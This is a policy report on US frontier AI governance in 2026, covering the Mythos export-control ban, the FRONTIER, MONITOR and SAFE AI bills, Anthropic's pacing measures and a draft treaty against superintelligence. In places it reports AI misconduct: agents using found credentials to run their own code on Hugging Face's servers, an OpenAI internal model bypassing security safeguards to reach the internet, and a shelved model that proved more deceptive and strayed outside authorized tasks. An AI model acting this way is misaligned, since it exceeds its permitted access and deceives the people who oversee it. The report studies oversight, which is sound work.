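On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic had announced that a new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Trump had delayed an earlier version of the order because he feared it would threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The final order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, points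 out that a president cannot create a licensing system without a law allowing it, and the order cited none.

Ten days later, the Department of Commerce used export controls instead. These restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those who live in the United States. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even those employed by American companies. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew both models from everyone the next day. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls against a live AI model.

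The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary tests, and that the ban deprived security teams of the best tools for finding and fixing weaknesses.

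Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces how the ban ended. On 26 June, Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of customers vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want it to become "the long-term default".

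An October analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review "voluntary" in name only. No law requires developers to submit models for review, but every developer has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market for 18 days, and a company that skipped the review would risk the same treatment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that its author predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

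The legal basis for the June ban is doubtful. Export law covers sending a controlled file abroad, but it is less clear that it covers letting a foreigner query a model on an American server. Phillips-Robins, an expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, said export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". But Congress exempted export decisions from the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions, so a company in Anthropic's position has few ways to challenge a ban.

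The administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards officials could use to deny it access to a model. They also feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Members of Congress need the framework too, since they are writing laws on the same subject. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

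The administration continues to set rules without legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The White House accord had included a promise of audits but no deadline.

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 5 December 2026. The bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

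| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Introduced on 3 December by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What triggers a review | Regular assessments, plus extra ones after incidents or major changes (July text) | A planned release | Planned internal use or release |
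| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Developer has not won approval | Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous |
| Who has to make the case | Government | Developer | Developer must meet safety standards; government must justify an emergency order |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER as a bipartisan bill on 23 July, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details how a blocking power could work. A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier if it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The verifier could examine the company's records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and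 Commerce at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". The Secretary would have to give the facts and reasons for the order in writing, apply any relevant test methods that Commerce had published, and state what would end it. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

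The July bill allows an order to be set aside, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Unless Congress provided otherwise, a developer could also challenge a decision under any of the three bills in federal court, as companies can with most agency decisions. Developers would therefore have more protection than Anthropic had in June. But a case could take months, and a model might be out of date by the time its developer won.

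The July text uses the same compute threshold as the state disclosure laws, so the Secretary could not have suspended most of the Claude models released in 2026. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. The drafters evidently expected ordinary models to grow past the threshold and did not plan for dangerous models that need less compute.

Politicians' views on state laws have changed quickly. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block models and would also override state AI laws. By December, all three main proposals left stronger state laws in force, including the audits that Illinois will require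 from 2028.

Late start dates are a bigger problem. Under the July text, Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules, and verifiers' assessments would not become compulsory until a year after it licensed the first verifier able to do them. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would begin 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, which makes it the most useful part of the draft for anyone who thinks, like Kokotajlo, that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027.

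### What an aviation-style licence assumes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and proposed a system like the one for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be officials, as at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

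Anthropic's lobbying has since raised doubts about how strong a law it wants. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model.

Before the FAA approves a new airliner, the manufacturer must show that the design meets published standards. For example, the wings must survive one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Each type of failure that could destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Approval usually takes several years. The system depends on experts agreeing on the tests, engineers knowing how planes fail and inspectors having enough time.

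There is no agreed set of tests for showing that an AI model is safe. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". Testers can run enough tasks to measure even rare misbehaviour, because many copies of a model can work at once. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves on fewer than one task in a million, they need about three million tasks in a row without misbehaviour. But the result is only meaningful if the tasks resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when a task looks like a test.

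Knowledge of how AI fails is patchy. Testers can check whether a model helps with pathogens or hacking because they know what such help would look like, but nobody had planned for hundreds of agents to organize an attack through folder names. Aviation also has unexpected failures. The FAA had approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused new software to push their noses down. Investigators could trace the fault, and regulators grounded the planes for about 20 months while Boeing fixed it. AI developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour so precisely.

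AI also leaves little time for inspection. The administration's reviews last at most 30 days, and a much stronger model may arrive within months. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers far faster than an airline can replace a fleet, as Anthropic showed in June. Regulators could therefore approve a model provisionally and recall it if problems appeared. This would not work for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

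Without reliable tests, the standard of proof strongly affects which models the government can block. Suppose 10 out of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test flags eight of them along with 19 of the 190 safe ones. Only about 30% of the 27 flagged models are dangerous. If the government had to prove that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it could not block any of them on this test alone. If developers had to show that a model was at least 95% likely to be safe, the government would block all 27, including the 19 safe ones. It would approve the other 173, two of which are dangerous.

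FRONTIER's July text seems to allow action on fairly weak evidence, because the Secretary must find a "material" risk of catastrophe but need not show that one is likely. A 30% chance that a model could kill thousands of people would surely count. Whether the risk was also "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending", would be a harder legal question. The bill's test for adequate safety measures is looser. Under it, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a verifier could accept a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, from a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits.

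### Objections to a blocking power

Critics fear that licensing would slow innovation and help China. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that standards developed by industry would adapt better to new technology than a government licence would. A 30-day review postpones each release by a month, but it need not reduce the number of releases, because a developer can work on its next model while it waits. The delay matters more if a rival is close behind, and a review with no time limit could do real damage.

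Unpredictable government action may hurt the industry more than a fixed delay. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). This is a good objection to what happened in June, but a weaker one to a law with published criteria, because customers could judge the risk in advance.

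AEI also warns that licensing can protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and tests that a new competitor cannot. FRONTIER's July text mostly avoids this problem by requiring verifiers only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. But as methods improve, a smaller company that is exempt could build a dangerous model cheaply. A rule based on capabilities would cover such companies but bring back some of the burden on small developers. The government could reduce that burden by paying for their tests.

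The most serious objection is that a government could use the power against its political opponents. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to cut off a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. The June ban gave critics a reason to worry because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the ban was meant to hurt a company the administration disliked. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic.

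Supporters can reply that the government has already blocked models without a dedicated law, so refusing to pass one would not remove the danger. A good law would limit the permitted reasons for blocking a model, require evidence and let a court check both. Amodei proposed limiting the power to his four risks and adding protections against political favouritism. The written findings in FRONTIER would also help. But the July text leaves the final decision with the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary would have to consult the official in charge of AI security, but appoints that official and could overrule them. Requiring an independent board to approve any order lasting more than a few days would be a better safeguard.

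Even a fair law would fail if nobody in government could judge a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another proposal for mandatory assessments and says the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. FRONTIER addresses this problem with a market of private verifiers, which could hire faster and pay more than a government agency. The Washington Examiner piece favours this approach because it would attract investment to the science of testing.

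Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess pay them. The 737 MAX is a warning, because the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the approval work. FRONTIER has stricter rules on independence, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the July text protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent. For so few companies, the SAFE AI Act's embedded government evaluators look like the better choice, as long as Congress pays enough to recruit them.

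A check before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. For example, neither the administration's voluntary review nor MONITOR's approval requirement would have applied to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to Senate leaders a week after the one to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for more examination of models before both internal use and release. The SAFE AI Act would require such tests and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

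FRONTIER's July text would let the government suspend internal use, but an emergency order might come too late. OpenAI's agents took about a day to go from finding credentials to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Even a verifier that recognized the danger at once would have been allowed three days to refer it to the Secretary. An order could have stopped the agents from attacking again, but tests before internal use would have been more likely to prevent the first attack.

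## Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training

Regulators would have more time to spot dangers if AI companies moved more slowly. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic has since begun to pace its own work, though only slightly.

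### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei argued that agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

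Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an earlier open letter called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and act coherently, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

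Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei wanted government support for the agreement between companies because rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

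### What Anthropic changed in November

On 30 November, Anthropic took further steps, which Amodei (2026) presented in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a voluntary start on rules he wants Congress to pass. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

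The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the training delay, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

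Amodei also announced a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's will last 14 days and apply to each model that advances the frontier. The company calls it an experiment, and the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei also proposed an industry-wide legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

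The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human involvement or understanding. He doesn't object to AI companies using models to write data-filtering code and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. Under a waiting period, regulators don't have to decide which kinds of help are dangerous, because the newest model is temporarily barred from all of them.

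Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. The METR staff working inside Anthropic are well placed to check.

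### The pledge Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level before adequate protections were ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it replaced the framework on 24 February 2026. Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The new version commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts.

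The November measures mostly fit Kaplan's reasoning, although they look like a reversal. The old pledge could have stopped Anthropic for years while its rivals carried on. A 14-day wait sets Anthropic back only slightly and predictably, and Amodei proposes the longer wait only as a law that would also bind competitors. Anthropic can also abandon its experiment at any time, as it abandoned the pledge. It could make the waiting period harder to drop quietly by adding it to its published safety framework, which California can enforce.

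On 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's second essay, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

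Amodei's defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

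OpenAI has also held back, but in response to specific faults. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

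OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade. Shelving a model keeps it from customers but doesn't in itself stop the company from using it for research. Under a waiting period, the company can sell a new model but cannot use it to build the next one. Shelving is therefore better against misuse, while a waiting period deals more directly with an intelligence explosion.

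### How a waiting period works

The waiting period starts when a developer finishes training a more capable model. Until it ends, researchers can use only older models to develop the next generation. Under Anthropic's version, the company can still use the new model for other purposes, such as safety research.

Suppose a successor takes 90 days to build with the newest model's help, and researchers work at half speed while they aren't allowed to use that model. During a wait of W days, they complete W/2 days of full-speed work, so the successor takes 90 + W/2 days. A 14-day wait adds 7 days per generation, and a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, adds 37.5. Five generations would take 450 days with no wait, 485 with the shorter wait and 637.5 with the longer one.

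How much the 14-day wait slows research depends on how much better the newest model is than the one before. If researchers could work 80% as fast with older models as with the newest, the wait would add only 2.8 days per generation, or 14 days over five generations.

A fixed wait also has a larger effect as research speeds up. If a generation took 30 days at full speed, researchers working at half speed would finish the successor in 60 days, before a 75-day wait was over, so the wait would at least double the time they needed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents this as an advantage, because the rule slows AI most when progress is fastest. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen can accept the rule too, since it would have little downside if they are right.

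A longer wait would also delay when a highly capable model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. The AI Futures Project suggested barring models from AI research until nine months after their training. The public would then usually get a model before the developer's researchers could use it, so society would have some warning of how AI was about to affect research.

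Inspectors would need to decide what counts as research that improves capabilities. A study of why a model deceives people might also reveal how to make it more capable. Inspectors would also need to decide when a model is new enough to start a waiting period. Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small upgrades.

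### Capping the compute used for research

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go to improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long.
2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
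3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each use.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.
5. The company moves compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work until it is under the cap.

In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. A 15% cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. Progress would slow by less, because researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

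labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes both people and AI. If labour stayed the same, the cap would reduce progress to about 52% of its former speed. But AI agents also need chips. If the cap reduced labour as much as compute, progress would fall to about 23% of its former speed.

Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. With this effect included, AI assistance explains less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. If Tadepalli is right, a compute cap would slow research more than METR's figure suggests.

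A company could cheat by renting chips that the auditor doesn't know about or by labelling capabilities research as safety work. The longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) concedes that the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but estimates that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that waiting periods need similar checks, because a company could secretly run its newest model on chips that nobody monitors.

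A regulator would also have to decide what to do with the freed compute. The AI Futures Project proposed that companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The companies would have to publish the safety research and most of its code. If a company disguised capabilities work as safety work, its competitors could then use its discoveries for free.

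In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled the opposite transfer, moving compute from customers to safety research. If full-speed development had a 75% chance of catastrophe, this transfer, made mostly early on, would reduce the chance to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the chance under the best policy Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. The result makes safety research look more valuable than delay, but it depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

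### Making progress depend on a safety case

Waiting periods and compute caps slow a company down whether or not its models are dangerous. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company can use or release a model only after convincing outside auditors that it won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei supports a version in which the government could block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

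In principle this is the best of the three methods, because companies slow down only when it makes them safer. A company could be allowed to move faster if it used a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or paid for better monitoring. More of the delay would also come late, when models are most dangerous and most useful for alignment research.

In the AI Futures Project's illustration, such a system would still allow each company an average risk of about 1% a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 40%. The assumed risk from racing ahead at full speed is 75%, so on those numbers the system would greatly reduce the risk but still leave it very high.

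Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models might go ahead with official approval. An auditor could also favour one company over another, and nobody could prove it. A compute cap is harder to abuse in this way because the same limit applies to everyone.

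Waiting for a bad safety verdict may also mean deciding too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. Thieves might steal a nearly dangerous model, or the methods for building one, before its developer has to make a safety case. For now, Westover would prefer a six-month wait, a tight cap on research compute, or both, while researchers learn to assess risk properly. This seems right as a starting point, since METR found that even Anthropic's risk report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. A safety case could still be a useful extra condition for the most capable models.

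### How much time each measure would buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
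| 14-day wait | Kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on research compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

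Lifland's figures are highly uncertain medians from a wide range of simulated futures. The assumption that a waiting period would cover every small improvement is generous, because a real law would probably exempt minor upgrades. The estimates for full automation of AI research are shorter than the totals in the five-generation example, which assumed that losing the newest model halves the speed of work every time.

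The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during it, so the January model will start from a better design than a November one would have. Lifland thinks the modeled effect is slightly too small. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, though, the delay sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks of progress. Better alignment and security could still make the delay worthwhile, but Lifland's estimate doesn't measure those benefits.

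A regulator could tighten either the cap or the waits, so a large difference between them doesn't show which method is better. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the cap as about equal or slightly better, and a combination of both as best. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more effect later, as models took over more of the work.

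### Whether to stop altogether

Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) adds that a country that halts might later have to resume from a worse position, whereas pacing lets it speed up or slow down as the danger changes.

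Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's measures to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. Even if each 14-day wait halted all progress and six more model generations remained before people lost control, the waits would delay that loss by only 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't.

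A reader who replied to StanislavKrym's post argued against this using hypothetical odds. If things had an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic building superintelligence quickly, but only a 60% chance with a rival building it, stopping alone would make the outcome worse. But this calculation leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to slow down. If a joint slowdown had a 95% chance of ending well, a unilateral stop would be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of bringing one about. That is a lot to expect from one company's example, though the threshold would be much lower for anyone who thinks Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals.

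Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people worry too much about stopping AI development for too long. If AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, society is unlikely to forget about it, so a mistaken pause would mostly delay the benefits, while a mistaken decision to continue might be irreversible. This is a strong argument for a worldwide pause, but it doesn't address the fear that if one country stopped alone, it would fall behind.

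That fear is mainly about China. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slowing down could lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

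In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, compute will increasingly determine how many researchers a country has. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. But even if three American companies split the country's compute equally, each would have about three times as much as all of China.

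These arguments suggest that the United States could tolerate a pause of several months, but they don't support a pause of several years, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, American companies would resume their research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

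## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

A pause lasting several years would require China to stop too, and eventually every other country that could build advanced AI. In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI proposed something milder in *Governance of superintelligence*. They called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. The agency would audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could limit how the developer used the resulting system. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. Developers could also agree to cap how much AI capabilities grow each year.

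OpenAI considered it too risky and difficult to stop superintelligence altogether. The cost of building it was falling and more groups were trying, so a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty to ban superintelligence, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. They believe the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. The ban could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on how to make superintelligence safe.

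They want a global ban because they estimate that even if the United States and China both stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Limits on training

Article I commits each country not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so Article IV limits compute instead, as the disclosure laws do:

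- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations is illegal.
- Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10^22 operations needs no permission.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10^23 operations.

The treaty would ban training above a hundredth of the compute threshold in the American disclosure laws, or a tenth of the European one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model from scratch. People could keep using existing models.

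Article III would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. That body's director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to use 10^23 operations to train a model that reads medical scans. This would take about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. The company would first have to let the technical body examine all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then visit the site, check that the company used only methods from an approved list, and give written permission. The technical body could relax these rules for medical technology, but the United States or China could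 veto the exemption. France would have no vote unless the Council admitted it as a member.

### Keeping track of chips

Article V requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Companies could keep their large data centres under monitoring, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

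Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. The table shows how Scher and colleagues would phase in the search. A banned run is one that reaches 10^24 operations.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to complete a banned run | Target for registration | Useful ways to find it |
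|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, undercover operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, undercover operations |

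The schedule should let inspectors register a cluster before its owner could finish a banned run, except at the very largest sites. Inspectors already know where most of those are and would go there first. The two-year target for the smallest clusters contradicts the 120-day deadline in Article V, so negotiators would have to change one of them.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Someone could spread these across thousands of small sites. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so electricity records would not reveal such a site.

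New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a registered site. Members could normally sell chips only to other members, which gives governments a reason to join.

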